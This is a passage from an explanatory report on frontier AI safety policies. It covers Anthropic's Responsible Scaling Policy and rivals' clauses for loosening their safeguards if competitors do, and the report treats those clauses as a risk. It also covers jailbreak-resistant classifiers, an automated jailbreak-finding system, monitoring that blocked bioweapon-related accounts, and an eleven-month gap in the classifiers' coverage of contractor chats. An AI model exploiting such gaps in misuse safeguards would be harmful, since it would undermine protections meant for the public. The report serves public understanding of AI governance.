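METR did not require a company to stop regardless of what its rivals did, so the critics are wrong if they think it did. They have more reason to complain about the impression Anthropic gave. Karnofsky conceded that the policy had been easy to read as a commitment to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for this.

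### What rivals promise

Other developers have reserved a similar freedom. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy, that allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. In its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind presented its safeguards as recommendations for the industry and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too.

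Each clause is reasonable for the company that wrote it, but together they allow one careless developer to weaken everybody's safeguards. Suppose a company has five rivals, each 90% likely to maintain its safeguards, and their decisions are independent. The chance that all five do so is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one fails to and gives the company a reason to relax its own.

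Karnofsky does not believe that any leading company will pause or slow down significantly because of such a policy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Although he opposed a pause, he wanted the industry to slow down, and proposed legislation with "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following his proposed principles voluntarily, but a law would apply them to its competitors too.

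### Better protection against misuse

Thresholds have most clearly succeeded in making AI harder to misuse. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's models resist weapons-related jailbreaks far better than they would have without something like its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company's researchers prioritized work on classifiers largely because the policy put pressure on them to make the safeguards robust.

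After the classifiers were invented, engineers had to build them into Anthropic's products and keep them fast and cheap, while other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked. The models needed the same protection on partners' platforms. Many of the people involved had other priorities, and Karnofsky thinks the work might have failed without a public goal and a senior official responsible for it, though he was less sure that the work deserved so much effort.

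The written justification for ASL-3 itself discouraged changes that increased risk, though it did not forbid them. When staff wanted to change a classifier or exempt a customer, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain it in the next update.

The safeguards have also had some commercial cost. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reported that Claude Fable 5 could outperform experts on some very complex biological tasks. The company therefore passed requests on subjects such as virology and toxicology to a different model, Claude Opus 5, which made Fable 5 unsuitable for professional biology research. In September 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026) reported that the company had blocked several accounts whose activity could have supported bioweapons development. This is evidence that the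 monitoring catches some people, but it doesn't show how many it misses.

Karnofsky concluded that targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable. Stopping jailbreaks met that description, and protecting weights against the most capable states did not. In the new Roadmap, Anthropic set itself a goal that fits his argument, which was to build, by January 2027, a system that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. By its own assessment in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic met the goal in October 2026, after comparing the system with reward programmes that ran from April to September.

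The protection also had a large gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that for eleven months the classifiers had not covered conversations between the company's models and its contractors. Anthropic disclosed this itself in its August Risk Report, a type of document it had not published before version 3.0.
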